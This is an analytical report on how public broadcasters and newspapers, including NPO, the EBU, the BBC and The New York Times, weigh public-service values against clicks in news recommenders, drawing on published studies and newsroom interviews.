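Editors who score public value are judging their own newsroom's work. NPO, which coordinates public broadcasting in the Netherlands, asks the audience instead. Meese and Herbertson report that NPO uses a mobile app to poll thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched. It turns the answers into a metric that it uses as a weight in its recommender. The system covers all kinds of programmes, not only journalism.

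The polls give the public a say only about programmes they chose to watch. People who dislike the look of a documentary never rate it, and a programme that the recommender hides will get few ratings. This bias could be stronger in the Dutch system than elsewhere, because several of its broadcasters each represent a particular social or religious movement and probably attract sympathetic viewers. A broadcaster could raise its average by pleasing loyal followers without trying to reach anyone else. Viewers may also rate a programme highly for public value simply because they enjoyed it.

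It is unclear how much the metric influences what people see. NPO's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes personal recommendations guided by public values such as diversity and reliability as an ambition. NPO had set up a central AI team and planned to invest €2.3 million in AI in 2026, but it was also preparing for large budget cuts. The two accounts need not conflict, because a metric may already have some weight in one part of a recommender while the wider aim remains unfulfilled. However, neither account gives the size of that weight or a test of its effect.

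NPO measures public value, but it is still hard to tell how well it provides it. *Focus op de kernwaarden*, a review of NPO by Evaluatiecommissie NPO, found that NPO's extensive annual reporting left the quality, reliability, diversity and independence of its programmes unclear. It also found too little about these core values in the performance agreements between NPO and the minister. An audience score can't make up for that, because viewers can say whether a programme seemed reliable, but most can't check whether it was.

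Meese and Herbertson want to build on the Dutch model without relying on people who have already chosen what to watch. Their five-stage method, "civic ground truth", uses the public's judgements of how important news is to society, which they plan to collect through a representative survey of Australians.

1. Collect every article that the popular site News.com.au publishes in a month, recording the headline, picture, byline and date.
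2. Use software to rate each headline for the fame of the people in it, emotional language, surprising combinations of words and similarity to clickbait.
3. Group articles with similar ratings and draw a sample from every group.
4. Show each respondent a random selection from the sample, with a short explanation of the public interest, and ask how far each article serves the respondent's own interest and the public's.
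5. Train a model to predict these answers from the features of the articles, so that it can score new articles for use in re-ranking.

The survey would include people who seldom follow the news, since click data and viewer polls largely leave them out. Meese and Herbertson also want to identify groups with different civic priorities and give each group its own scores, so that the majority's view of what matters does not override everyone else's.

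The last stage is the weakest. Fame, emotion and surprise help explain why people notice a headline, but they are weak evidence of the story's importance. A minister's resignation over hospital deaths and a singer's divorce could both produce a headline with a famous name and negative, unexpected words. Respondents would probably tell them apart easily, but a model that used only these features might give them similar scores. Publishers could also raise a story's score by rewording its headline. Adding the article's subject to the model would help with both problems.

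Respondents may also overstate their interest in serious news to make a good impression. Meese and Herbertson acknowledge this but suggest it could be useful, since they want people to answer as citizens. That is reasonable if the score is meant to show what people think society needs, but the score would be a poor guide to what they will read. When they published the plan in 2025, Meese and Herbertson had nearly finished the questionnaire and the set of articles but had not yet run the survey or tested the scores on readers.

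### A language model with a checklist

Members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, share news through a project called A European Perspective. According to Papadopoulos (2026), in *Strengthening European Public Service Media*, the project has 22 participating organisations and partners in 18 countries, and handles over 3,000 stories a day. Editors and survey respondents cannot rate that many, so the project's Public Service Algorithm uses a large language model to score them.

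Jiménez and López Garrido told EBU members in *Innovation in Digital News* (2024) that the algorithm began as a partnership between Swedish Radio and France Télévisions. A committee of mostly senior editors chose four criteria. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) publishes the full instructions, in which each criterion is worth up to five points.

| Criterion | One point for each of these |
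|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | verifiable facts; essential details; an expert voice; at least two sources, all named; broader insights |
| Diversity | focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority; focus on a disadvantaged age group or a disability; focus on a gender or sexual minority; personal testimony; explanation of the group's vulnerability or the effect on it |
| Cross-border relevance | a value such as human rights or democracy; detailed explanation of a social or political challenge; a local or national response to a global issue; impact on people across Europe; original reporting |
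| Forward-looking | how those involved will act; details of a constructive approach; an innovative response to a major challenge; a way to improve everyday life; sufficient background |

Checklists make the scores easy to inspect, and the model also must explain its reasons before giving a number. But adding up points can change what a criterion means. A thorough report on discrimination against Roma families, with testimony and an explanation of the causes, would get three points out of five for diversity. To get all five, a story would have to focus on an ethnic minority, on age or disability, and on gender or sexuality. For in-depth analysis, an investigation based on confidential sources doesn't get the point for naming all its sources, although protecting a source may be the only way to get the story.

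The checklists are also easy to game. A reporter could add a second named source, a quotation from a professor and a sentence about Europe without understanding the subject any better. Under its instructions for original reporting, the model should look for a journalist's byline and exclude stories credited only to news agencies, so putting a staff reporter's name on agency copy might earn a point. Jiménez and López Garrido plan a later version that would help journalists make sure their stories include the key aspects of the public service objectives. That could improve reporting, as the ratings seem to have done at Swedish Radio, but everyone would also learn how to raise a score.

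Mel and Noir tested eight language models on 30 randomly chosen articles, all in English translation. Editors from the participating broadcasters rated the same articles. Of the 30 editors recruited, 27 took part, and some rated only a few articles. Their ratings varied widely, with one editor giving an average of 0.18 points for diversity and another giving 3.2.

The researchers nevertheless report good reliability, from 0.75 for the forward-looking criterion to 0.94 for in-depth analysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures are for the average of many editors' ratings, in which individual differences largely cancel out. If each average combined ten editors, a single editor's rating would have a reliability of 0.62 for in-depth analysis and 0.23 for forward-looking, by the standard conversion. At Swedish Radio, one duty editor normally rates each story. Its criteria are different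 and may be clearer, but a reliable average across a large panel doesn't mean that one editor's ratings are reliable.

The best two models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each included four of the editors' top five articles in their own top five. (Mel and Noir give the overlap as 75%, but four out of five is 80%.) Three models matched only two. Choosing at random would match fewer than one on average, so even the weakest models' rankings reflected some of the editors' judgement. But with so few articles, one more or one fewer match changes the result by 20 percentage points, and choosing the best of eight models by its score on the same 30 articles makes it look better than it is. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may follow the instructions more accurately, but they would still deduct a point for confidential sources if the checklist told them to.

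The EBU uses the algorithm for YEP News, a public news site it launched in March 2025. The site launched with contributions from eleven public broadcasters, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative. The algorithm scores every article in the shared collection from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Editors can see the reasons and correct the scores, and their corrections help improve the system. According to its website, YEP News is testing the algorithm to preselect the stories it displays.

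Mel and Noir expect editors to use the scores as a threshold, so stories with almost the same score can be treated very differently. Editors will notice a dull story that scores above the threshold, but they may never open a good one that scores below it. Corrections based only on the selected stories would do little to improve how the system scores the rest. Regularly checking a random sample of rejected articles would reduce this risk. The published evaluation compares the model with editors and does not measure any effect on readers. Mel and Noir plan to examine how audiences respond, and mention engagement as one way to assess the impact of the selected stories. If engagement became the main test of success, the EBU would be judging the system by clicks, even though it was designed as an alternative to them.

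### Who should assign the scores?

In each of these systems, somebody decides what counts as public value before anyone rates a story. Senior editors wrote the checklists that the language model applies. Meese and Herbertson take their questions from Australian law and earlier research, and acknowledge that this limits how far the public defines the value. Deciding what counts as public value and judging whether a story has it require different things, so different people can do them.

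The public has a strong claim to decide what counts as valuable, especially where it pays for the service. Journalists may otherwise favour qualities that other journalists admire. News organisations could ask a representative sample of people how much they value investigations, local coverage or new voices, and use the answers to help set the points for each. But a majority may care little about news that matters a great deal to a small minority, so a broadcaster with a legal duty to serve everyone can't rely on surveys alone.

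Judging a story often takes knowledge that the audience lacks. A listener can say whether an interview was moving, but probably doesn't know that no reporter had visited the town for a year, or that the main claim came from a press release. Local editors are more likely to know both. They also have an interest in the result, so someone else should check their ratings, but the editors should still do the rating. A language model can apply their judgement to more stories than people could read, provided that editors keep checking the model against new examples.

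Swedish Radio is well placed to test its own scores, because all its local newsrooms use the same criteria. It could send a random sample of clips to editors in another part of the country, without telling them the original ratings or where the clips had appeared. If the two sets of ratings differed widely in both directions, the criteria would need clearer definitions. If the home newsroom's ratings were consistently higher, that would suggest its editors were generous to their own colleagues, or the outside editors had missed something only a local would know. The editors would have to talk to each other to find out which.

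## The BBC and The New York Times: click-trained models with editorial rules and review

Swedish Radio includes its editors' ratings in the score that ranks each story. The BBC and The New York Times more often leave the score to a model that learns from people's behaviour. Editors decide which stories the model can choose from, and rules block or move some of its choices. At the BBC, editors must also approve a sample of the model's output before release. Most of what is known about both systems comes from the people who build them. They have been frank about some weaknesses, but outsiders can't check most of their results.

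### From algorithm to release at the BBC

The BBC recommends only its own material, which has already passed through its editorial process. A recommender can still do harm by pairing items badly, showing a distressing story to a child or giving some subjects far more exposure than others. BBC data scientists, editors and product managers describe five stages a new recommender goes through.

1. Exploration. Data scientists look for algorithms that are likely to bring more engagement than the current system without doing worse in other ways. They rely mainly on offline measures of accuracy, such as NDCG, and on coverage.
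2. Model selection. They explain the trade-offs, such as higher accuracy but lower coverage, and choose an algorithm together with editors and product managers from the service that will use it. Running costs also count.
3. Optimization. This would normally mean maximising a number, but the BBC has no number for its public service values. The team aims for a benchmark that editors accept instead. Editors check how the available content is labelled and compile a list of difficult test cases.
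4. Refinement. Data scientists run the test cases through a prototype. Editors score the results in an internal web tool and add comments, and the data scientists adjust the algorithm or add business rules. They repeat this until the scores reach the agreed threshold.
5. Monitoring. The recommender runs on live content, but only staff see its output. The BBC releases it to the public once it has met the threshold for a set number of weeks in a row.

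Because engagement comes first in this sequence, data scientists may discard an algorithm that predicts clicks poorly before any editor sees its recommendations, even if editors would have liked them. The team can return to an earlier stage if the results disappoint, but editors can't ask for an alternative they don't know about.

### The editors' test

Editors fill the test list with content likely to cause trouble, such as political, legal or distressing stories. They also consider each item's date, location, language and priority. A random sample might not include any criminal trials, for example. If a recommender placed an old article about a defendant's past beside a report of their trial, it could prejudice the jury and put the BBC in contempt of court.

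*Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022) is an outside study of this work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The institute interviewed 11 BBC staff and people at six other European public broadcasters. The BBC was a partner in the project, so the study is not entirely independent. One case study covers the recommender behind "You might be interested in", a box of four articles that appears partway through BBC News stories.

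The team began in 2018 with six offline measures, including NDCG, intra-list diversity and the age of the recommended articles. Sometimes a prototype scored higher than its rivals, but editors didn't like it. They asked for more depth or more breadth, and the data scientists had to work out what they meant.

The team therefore made the editors' judgement its main test. Editors graded each list of recommendations as unacceptable, inappropriate, satisfactory or appropriate, and explained their grades. They agreed to allow no unacceptable lists and at most 10% inappropriate ones. The team chose a model that matched articles by their words and the tags editors had given them, instead of learning from clicks. This suited the editors' requirements and was easy to explain. (The BBC's audio and video recommenders do learn from what people play.) Editors approved the system by May 2020.

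Requiring several good weeks in a row makes the test much stricter. Suppose 1% of a recommender's lists are unacceptable and editors check 50 randomly chosen lists a week. They would have a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong in a given week, but only a 13% chance of finding nothing wrong four weeks in a row. Checking 200 lists in one week would be just as likely to catch a fault of this kind, but checking over several weeks also covers more varied news, which matters because a recommender that works in a quiet week may fail during an election.

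Editors can check only a small share of what a recommender produces, and personalisation makes this a bigger problem because every reader may get a different list. Some faults also don't show up in any single list. For example, each set of four articles could be appropriate while the system hardly ever recommended a story from Wales, although the BBC's charter requires it to serve all the UK's nations and regions. Editors would notice this only by counting stories across thousands of lists.

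### The BBC's business rules

Business rules enforce some of what editors learn from testing. For the BBC News box, these rules limited recommendations to articles from the past few weeks in the right language. They also covered contempt of court, elections and suitability for children. Data scientists also write automated tests that pair an input with the output editors want, to catch later changes that break something.

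*Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) is a study of recommenders at the BBC and VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. It is based on interviews with 16 managers and specialists, mainly about video streaming. The BBC's editorial lead for recommenders gave programmes about suicide and eating disorders as an example of content that a rule ranks lower. The BBC doesn't want to exclude these programmes, but it wants them to appear only when they are very relevant.

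In 2021 the rules for BBC Sounds, the broadcaster's audio app, removed programmes a listener had already heard, allowed only one episode per series, and left out local radio the listener had never played. The local radio rule was sensible in that it kept Newcastle traffic news from being recommended to someone in Cornwall. But it could also work against a public service aim, because people who had never tried local radio wouldn't be offered the station for their own area. The team had taken over its rules from the outside supplier whose system it was replacing, and then checked whether they still made sense.

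### Judging success by clicks after release

Once a recommender is live, the BBC judges its success mainly by click-through rate, an approach its staff call naive. They acknowledge that no established set of metrics captures the BBC's values, and that click-through rate covers only a single session and may favour things people already know they want. Measuring whether people come back would be more informative, but it would still leave out most of the BBC's public purposes.

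Under this arrangement, later tuning can lower editorial quality, because each version only has to pass the editors' test, and the one with the highest CTR is then chosen. Suppose one version of a recommender produces 3% inappropriate lists and has a CTR of 4.0%, while a second produces 9% and has a CTR of 4.2%. Both meet the editors' limit of 10%, so an A/B test judged by CTR selects the second. After several such choices, the system could end up barely acceptable to editors. Editors monitored the BBC News box every week after its release, which would help them notice a decline, but they would find it hard to reject a version that met the standard they had agreed to. The BBC could prevent this by also requiring each new version to score at least as well with editors as the one it replaces.

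BBC Sounds shows how a broad duty becomes a count of clicks. The charter requires the BBC to serve all audiences. For the Sounds team, this became goals that included attracting more young listeners, and the product manager's main target was to reach 900,000 people under 35 by March 2022. In A/B tests of the new recommender, the team optimised for clicks, plays and completed plays. Interactions with the "Recommended for You" row rose by 59%, and by 103% among people under 35. These gains are large, but they don't show that Sounds reached any new young people. Listeners may also have moved from other rows in the app, as readers of Google News apparently did in the 2010 test described earlier.

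Before those tests, 30 BBC employees under 35 had compared recommendations from the old and new systems without knowing which was which. Over 60% preferred the new ones. The comparison helped convince managers to go ahead, but it measured only BBC employees' preferences.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found similar practices at other public broadcasters. Most measured engagement and some form of diversity, usually the number of different items or categories that people saw. Broadcasters focused more on diversity and universality than on values such as accountability because diversity and universality were easier to turn into recommender objectives. The institute also points out that by the time a broadcaster runs a live test, it has already paid for the system, so it may keep the system even if it offers the public little.

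Managers may also deliberately put growth first. The BBC's chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that an algorithm should first find out what people like, to show them that the BBC has something for them, and only then introduce them to a wider range. There is a public service argument for this order, since a broadcaster can't inform people who never use it. But unless someone defines when the BBC has done enough to win a person over, it could keep putting off the wider range indefinitely.

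VRT had less freedom to postpone it. Its contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens people's tastes, so it created a "taste score". The score is 0 if someone watches only one of six categories and 100 if their viewing is spread evenly across all six. The media regulator reported that the score doubled between September and December 2022 among people who had started with a low one. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because a person who watches only drama one month will often watch something else the next. The regulator also attributed part of the rise to programmes that editors had picked by hand. The contract did give VRT's managers a figure to watch besides viewing, but the manager of the streaming service later said that data staff seldom mentioned taste-broadening any more because they had other priorities.

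### What the BBC has changed since 2025

The BBC has since tied personalisation more closely to growth. Savage (2025), in *BBC Will Deploy AI to Engage 'News Avoiders' and Under-25s*, reported that BBC News was creating a department for growth, innovation and AI, which would offer more personalised content and focus on people under 25. According to TVBEurope's *BBC News appoints director of AI, innovation and growth*, its director came from Meta, where she had managed media partnerships. Data scientists still describe working with editors as part of building recommenders, and two of them discussed it in the Recsperts podcast episode *Recommender Systems at the BBC with Alessandro Piscopo and Duncan Walker* (2025).

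In June 2026 the BBC announced that people could swipe from one vertical video to the next in its News app. It promised "trusted, high-quality journalism" in a format that suits people's habits, but did not explain in the announcement how the app orders the clips. The order matters more in this format than on a page of headlines, because people see one clip at a time and can't scan the alternatives.

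The BBC has also tried to measure its effect on society directly. Owen (2026), in *People who use the BBC more...*, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 adults that the BBC ran in January. The survey covered trust and cohesion, which are much closer to the BBC's mission than clicks are. But people who already trust institutions may be more likely to use the BBC, and a data scientist can't use a survey about the whole organisation to decide which of two rankings is better. The BBC could ask the same questions of people in each group of a long A/B test. Any difference would probably be small, so the test would need many participants. It would also cost money, and the BBC has to cut £500 million by 2028.

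### How The New York Times fills its home page

Software now helps fill nearly half of The New York Times's home page. Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the newspaper, explained the system in an article that Nieman Lab republished in 2024. The page is divided into modules, such as one for features and one for sport, and the software works on each separately in three steps.

The first is pooling, in which either editors select the stories eligible for a module, or the newsroom sets rules and software finds matching stories.

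The second is ranking, usually with a method called a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them has to try each one to learn which pays best, but loses money on the poor ones. A bandit algorithm similarly shows readers different stories, records their responses and shows the successful stories more often, while occasionally trying the others. "Contextual" means that the algorithm also uses information about the reader, such as location or reading history. *The journalistic newsfeed* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019) describes an early example. Editors chose about 30 stories a day for a section called Editors' Picks, and the algorithm learned which of them readers in each place were most likely to click.

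The newspaper can combine the bandit's ranking with a measure of editorial importance. Either editors rank the stories in the pool themselves, or software infers each story's importance from where editors placed it on the home page and how long they kept it there. The second method saves work, but editors may leave a story in a good position because it is attracting clicks, in which case the measure partly reflects popularity. If the measure also counted positions that the algorithm had chosen, the algorithm would be learning from its own decisions. UXDX's *Data Science at The New York Times*, a summary of a 2025 conference talk by the newspaper's chief data scientist, Chris Wiggins, notes that his team checks such rankings with editors instead of treating the scores as the truth.

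The third step, finishing, applies rules to the ranked list. Editors and data scientists developed several controls for the features module, one of the most widely read parts of the page.

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pinning | keeps a story at the top for every reader until an editor removes the pin |
| Exposure boosting | starts a story at the top and moves it down at a rate editors choose, until the bandit takes over |
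| Exposure minimum | guarantees every story a number of displays before the bandit takes over |
| Already-read and already-seen filters | lower stories that a reader has opened or has seen several times |
| Smart refreshing | counts displays close together as one, so that the page doesn't change too fast for frequent visitors |

Within these limits, the algorithm's goal is engagement. Yang gives this as the goal for the features module, along with showing readers newly published work. Data scientists and editors agree on a success score for each module, but Wiggins's team belongs to the business side of the company and works on subscriptions, retention and helping readers discover stories. Wiggins acknowledges that subscription figures arrive slowly. By the time the team knows who has stayed for six months, readers' behaviour and the product may have changed.

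An exposure minimum reduces clicks by an amount that the newspaper can estimate. Suppose a module has 100,000 displays a day and 20 stories. Readers click the best story 5% of the times it is shown, and the average across all 20 stories is 3%. If the bandit showed only the best story, it would get 5,000 clicks. With a minimum of 2,000 displays per story, the 40,000 required displays bring in 1,200 clicks and the other 60,000, all given to the best story, bring in 3,000, a loss of 16%. With a minimum of 500, the loss is 4%. In practice the best story isn't known in advance, so some of the required displays would have been needed anyway to find it. The Times sets its minimums by discussing them with editors and running A/B tests.

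Editors had worried that less popular stories would disappear, but the minimums reassured them enough to allow an algorithm in a prominent part of the page. Journalists also couldn't find their own stories on the home page, because the filter had removed anything they had already read. The team built a browser extension that shows editors which stories are eligible and what different readers see.

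The newspaper made the system permanent for the features module in spring 2024. Yang reports that it reduced daily updates to the module by a third and raised overall engagement, partly because stories with a longer shelf life stayed on the page longer. It also increased engagement with the company's other brands, such as Cooking and the product-review site Wirecutter. Yang gives no figures for engagement, and none of these results shows whether readers saw more of the stories editors considered important. The newspaper already calculates importance scores, so it could find out by comparing the average score of the stories readers saw before and after the change.

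### Rules compared with weights

A rule applies however many clicks a story would attract. Newsrooms need such rules to avoid contempt of court, because no gain in readership would justify disrupting a trial. A rule is also easy to explain to a reporter who asks why a story has disappeared. A weight is less certain to put a story where an editor wants it. In the earlier example with three stories, the council budget story came first only when public value had more than half of the weight, whereas an editor could have simply pinned it to the top.

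One disadvantage of rules is their sharp cutoffs. A rule that excludes articles older than two weeks removes a 15-day-old article even if it explains the subject far better than a 13-day-old one. The rule also treats an article from this morning the same as one from 13 days ago. The click-trained model selects from the eligible articles, so a system with many rules can still depend on clicks for most of its choices.

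Newsrooms tend to add a rule for each new problem, and the rules can interfere with one another. Going from 10 rules to 40 raises the number of pairs that might conflict from 45 to 780. Engineers also complain that different teams write rules inconsistently. The BBC's team would like to replace some of its block lists with estimates of how likely an item is to be inappropriate in a particular context, which would work more like weights.

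Weights suit differences of degree better than rules do. A director at VRT described a programme about how sport brings communities together, which the broadcaster's algorithm rated no higher than a football match. A rule would help little here because VRT would not want to ban football, but a higher score for the community programme would make it more prominent.

In 2021, NPO, the Dutch broadcasting organisation that polls its audience about public value, told the Ada Lovelace Institute about its experiments with a special section of recommendations. A panel of 1,500 experts and members of the public had scored programmes from 1 to 100. When NPO gave these scores too much weight, far fewer people watched what it recommended, so it settled on a low weight. This may have been a reasonable compromise, since a recommendation has no public value if nobody watches it.

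Staff may also resist weights that leave them too little control. Reuters Institute's *Personalised news* reports that some digital staff at Swedish Radio called the broadcaster's scoring system a "straitjacket". Some editors pinned stories or changed their publication times to make the stories more visible. Colleagues can see and discuss a pinned story, but a false publication time corrupts the data the ranking depends on. A system based on weights therefore still needs a few rules, including one that lets editors overrule it openly.

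The New York Times already has a routine for adjusting weights, but for commercial aims. Its paywall software balances new subscriptions against how much people read before they have to pay, and Wiggins described monthly "knob meetings" where staff chose the balance. Editors and data scientists could set the weight of editorial importance on the home page in the same way, after reviewing how the previous month's setting affected clicks and the stories readers saw.

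## Interviews and observation in newsrooms: which values get built and which do not

The BBC and The New York Times have enough staff for editors and data scientists to test and adjust rankings together. Many recommender teams are much smaller. Kareem and colleagues interviewed staff at nine organisations, including the BBC, the Los Angeles Times, Der Spiegel and the Norwegian media group Schibsted. At seven of them, the team had about ten people or fewer. One data scientist's team had four people, all generalists because the organisation needed staff who could change the whole product rather than perfect one part of it. Such interviews, and researchers' observations of teams at work, help explain why a newsroom may not build a value into its recommender even when it wants to.

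### What gets in the way

One of these organisations dropped personalisation after six months, partly so that everyone would get the same newspaper. An engineer there also worried about echo chambers, in which people meet only views they already hold, and described the computing power that recommenders need as a big challenge. It is hard to say which of these possible reasons decided the matter. The organisation now puts more work into categories that readers can filter by, and may bring personalisation back. At another organisation, a member of the product team said that they were "just not a tech company" and didn't want to collect much personal data.

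Problems with data, old computer systems or other infrastructure were more common than disagreements about values. Eight of the 15 people named them, including staff at every kind of organisation, while only four mentioned communication with editors.

*Balancing Needs and Values* (van Es and Nguyen, 2026) describes workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and technical staff at a leading Dutch online news platform. They tended to prioritise technical work that fitted immediate business goals. Van Es and Nguyen attribute this to practical reasons rather than ill intent or an unwillingness to explore other values. They also found that some of those involved had misconceptions about recommenders.

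Van Es also co-leads *Beyond clicks! Value-driven recommendations*, a project with the publisher DPG Media. The project description lists political neutrality, understandable news and reaching a broad audience among the values that matter besides reading and loyalty. Suppose a team has a spare month and must choose between building a better click model and a measure of political neutrality. For the click model, it already has the data, a standard test and a metric that managers watch. For neutrality, it would first need labels for thousands of articles, a definition that editors accept and a way to tell whether a new version is better. The team chooses the click model, and the same reasons apply the next time it has a spare month, so nobody works on neutrality even though nobody decided against it.

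### Values that nobody is responsible for

When an organisation chooses its values, staff can agree on one and still leave it to somebody else to act on. Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh (2021) interviewed 17 people at Het Financieele Dagblad (FD) and the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a Swiss daily, in 2018 and 2019 for *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*, the Dutch and Swiss study mentioned earlier. They showed each person 34 cards, each naming a value, and asked which values were most important for a recommender.

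Few of them brought up public service. A product owner at FD, which specialises in financial news, said, "We do not have a public role." Journalists were more likely to raise it, but they saw it as the foundation of everything the newspaper did. That doesn't tell a developer what to build, though it may be a deeper commitment than a term in a formula.

Many interviewees also wanted privacy to be handled across the whole organisation. This worked at NZZ, where a company-wide policy led the team to keep personally identifiable information out of the recommender. The policy gave developers a requirement they could check. Without a similar requirement for public service, each department can assume that another is looking after it. Swedish Radio avoided this problem by turning its duty to be distinctive into ratings for every story, as *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* describes.

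People can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. At FD and NZZ, data scientists associated trust with careful handling of readers' data, while user-experience researchers, who study how people use a product, associated it with transparency. For journalists and product managers, trust depended on the quality of the journalism. They could all support trust as a goal yet expect different software. Kareem and colleagues summarise a similar finding from the BBC, where Hannes Cools interviewed 22 people, most of them in technical jobs. The BBC's policies and AI principles called for transparency and explainability, but teams interpreted and acted on these terms differently.

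Staff rejected some values openly. One FD journalist compared cultural plurality to quotas for management jobs and doubted that it would produce the best stories. A project manager considered inclusiveness and social cohesion unimportant for the organisation. Supporters of the critical model of democracy would object to these choices, but they could find out who made them and why.

### Values missing from the data

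To define a measure of a value, a team needs data that reflect it. In *Designing What's News*, Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley (2021) followed a project at a Danish regional publisher, which they call MedieHuset to protect the staff's identity, from May 2019 to September 2020. They attended meetings, spent days with the developers and interviewed eight key people.

MedieHuset's data scientists worked in the marketing department. They used collaborative filtering, with the same basic algorithm as a sister project that recommended commercial deals. One of them called the choice of data "a little off the shelf", because the team used clicks and reading times that the company already collected. Editors took part in the project but rarely questioned these choices. The team had particular trouble with three editorial values: timeliness, local relevance and importance to society.

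News becomes less relevant gradually, unlike a deal, which is either available or not. MedieHuset's articles had no field for how long they would stay relevant, so the algorithm could recommend old news. An editor suggested that journalists estimate a lifetime for each article. A data scientist proposed using reader traffic instead, partly because journalists might exaggerate lifetimes to get more views. The editor objected that people might still click on a report of a traffic jam after the road had cleared. Journalists know when a story stops being true or useful, but they have an interest in keeping their own work visible. Swedish Radio's life-span ratings carry the same risk of exaggeration, though duty editors assign them rather than the reporters.

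The publisher's mission was to support local democracy, but the system had no filter for geography. In a test, most readers got local stories because they had read local stories before. A reader who had mostly read about sport got mostly sport. The editor suggested a rule that half of all recommendations must be local. If a list of ten included two local stories, the software would replace three of the others. But five reports on the town's football club would satisfy the rule, even if the council had just voted to close a school. Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley make the more general point that a fixed share defines how much local news people get, but not what kind.

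Some judgements are harder still to turn into data. Journalists at FD had investigated misconduct by the chief executive of a large Dutch company. They had checked the facts and heard both sides, but they worried that the damage to the executive's career would be disproportionate. In a printed newspaper, editors could put such a story in a less prominent place or leave out the large photograph. A recommender trained on clicks would probably make it more prominent, because readers find these stories very interesting. The journalist who described the case to Bastian and colleagues didn't see how a recommender could take proportionality into account.

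An editor could add a label that stops the story from rising above a certain position, which would be an ordinary business rule and easy to build. Recognising which stories need the label is harder, because it depends on what journalists know about the people involved. For reasons like this, one FD data scientist wanted humans always to have a part in recommendations.

### Values that never get a weight

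Even a value with a usable measure may not get any weight in the ranking, as happened to diversity and coverage at FD.

At MedieHuset, editors deliberately kept importance to society out of the software. One editor gave the example of an incident at a school that could matter to schools all over the region. The editors did not trust the algorithm to recognise such a story, so they planned to place it by hand at the top of the page, where everyone would see it. In a crisis like the COVID-19 pandemic, they would turn the algorithm off. This arrangement protects the biggest stories, but a story that just missed one of the reserved places would have to compete on predicted clicks alone.

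A newsroom could also let readers adjust the weights, for example to get more politics and less sport. One data scientist told Kareem and colleagues that every news site had tried giving users full control and then "disbanded it". Reader control made it harder for the organisation to push a story, for journalistic or other reasons. "Every" is probably an exaggeration, since another data scientist's team was still interested in reader control, and NZZ staff described features meant to give users "transparency and control". Still, the remark points to a conflict between two editorial values, readers' autonomy and editors' judgement, that would exist even without commercial pressure.

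News organisations have also given low priority to explaining recommendations to readers. Most interviewees at FD and NZZ considered transparency important for a recommender. Years later, none of the nine organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied reported using formal methods to explain recommendations, although one showed readers simple labels such as "based in the area". A data scientist saw no business advantage in explanations. An engineer said that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Some teams liked the idea of explanations but put current projects first or lacked the time. The lack of questions is weak evidence that readers don't care, because people seldom ask about a system they haven't noticed.

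### Results that arrive too late

A team has to measure whether a new version is better before releasing it. The product manager who wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform could test only their effect on clicks and plays. Measuring loyalty takes longer and usually requires more people.

Suppose that 2% of a newspaper's subscribers cancel each month and a new ranking would lower this to 1.8%. The newspaper would need about 73,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one month, at the usual 5% significance level. A three-month test would need about 25,000 in each group, because more people would have had time to cancel. FD had around 98,000 subscriptions in 2019, enough for the three-month test but not the one-month test, if all of them could be included. The team could run several tests of clicks in three months. A team that has to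 show regular progress is therefore likely to choose rankings by clicks, even if everyone agrees that loyalty matters more.

MedieHuset's project had more basic problems. Gartry (2024), in *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news*, reports that the publisher abandoned it and now uses the algorithm only for a newsletter. Hartley told Gartry in an interview that the recommendations loaded so slowly that empty boxes appeared on the site. The company had put its resources into building the algorithm and given none to the people who maintained the website. When the developers needed a change, the maintenance staff asked them to submit a request and offered to deal with it the following month.

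Researchers often recommend closer cooperation between journalists and technical staff, as Møller (2022) does in *Between personal and public interest*. At MedieHuset, an editor and the data scientists met regularly and discussed journalistic values in detail, but Hartley said that no coherent team was responsible for bringing everyone's experience together. Hartley also thought the editors had wanted to include a lot of values in one algorithm. The discussions produced sensible proposals, but these needed new data fields, working web pages and people to maintain both.

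### Rules and dashboards after launch

Someone has to keep a recommender's rules up to date once it is running. The interviewee who described several versions of the rule against political suggestions did not think any of them was wrong. But if editors change which titles count as political, someone has to find and correct every version, and any recommender whose version is missed will keep following the old policy.

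Even a simple rule can have unintended effects. One engineer described how "most read" lists usually count clicks over the past 24 hours. At four in the afternoon, this can put yesterday's most popular story first. The list follows its definition, but a reader who expects today's news would consider it out of date. Kareem and colleagues recommend documenting when each rule takes effect. A team could use this record to find rules that no longer do anything or that remove more stories than editors meant to remove.

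Dashboards can reveal larger failures. Three organisations used them to show editors how their recommenders behaved. One product team member found it "very compelling" that they could now use real data to show colleagues that "we are not doing what you asked", and also where the system did represent the organisation's values. Without such data, an editor who suspects the recommender neglects a value has only examples, which engineers can dismiss as exceptions.

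However, a dashboard covers only what somebody decided to measure. At another organisation, product staff used theirs to explain to editors why an article they had expected to do well had failed to attract young readers. That information is useful, but it is about popularity. A newsroom that can look up how many young people clicked a story, but not how important its editors considered it, will tend to settle arguments in favour of clicks.

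### How much power editors have

Despite these losses, editors often have considerable power. For *Recommended for You* (2021), Møller contacted all 19 national daily newspapers in Denmark, Norway and Sweden in the winter of 2020–21. Seventeen used recommenders and 14 personalised them. More than a third of the newspapers had taken precautions, such as protecting the top stories or creating safe pools of articles for the software to promote. A quarter of the recommenders accepted editors' input on how important a story was to the public. In the journal version, *Recommended for you* (2022), Møller concludes that newspapers made only limited use of recommenders because they were reluctant to hand over editorial control and worried about losing a shared news agenda.

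Editors outside Scandinavia have kept similar powers. Software arranges almost all of the home page of Canada's Globe and Mail, but Gartry reports that editors always choose the top three stories, whether or not readers are likely to want them. In the interviews by Kareem and colleagues, editors had a central role everywhere except at the two news aggregators, which still had business rules based on their own values.

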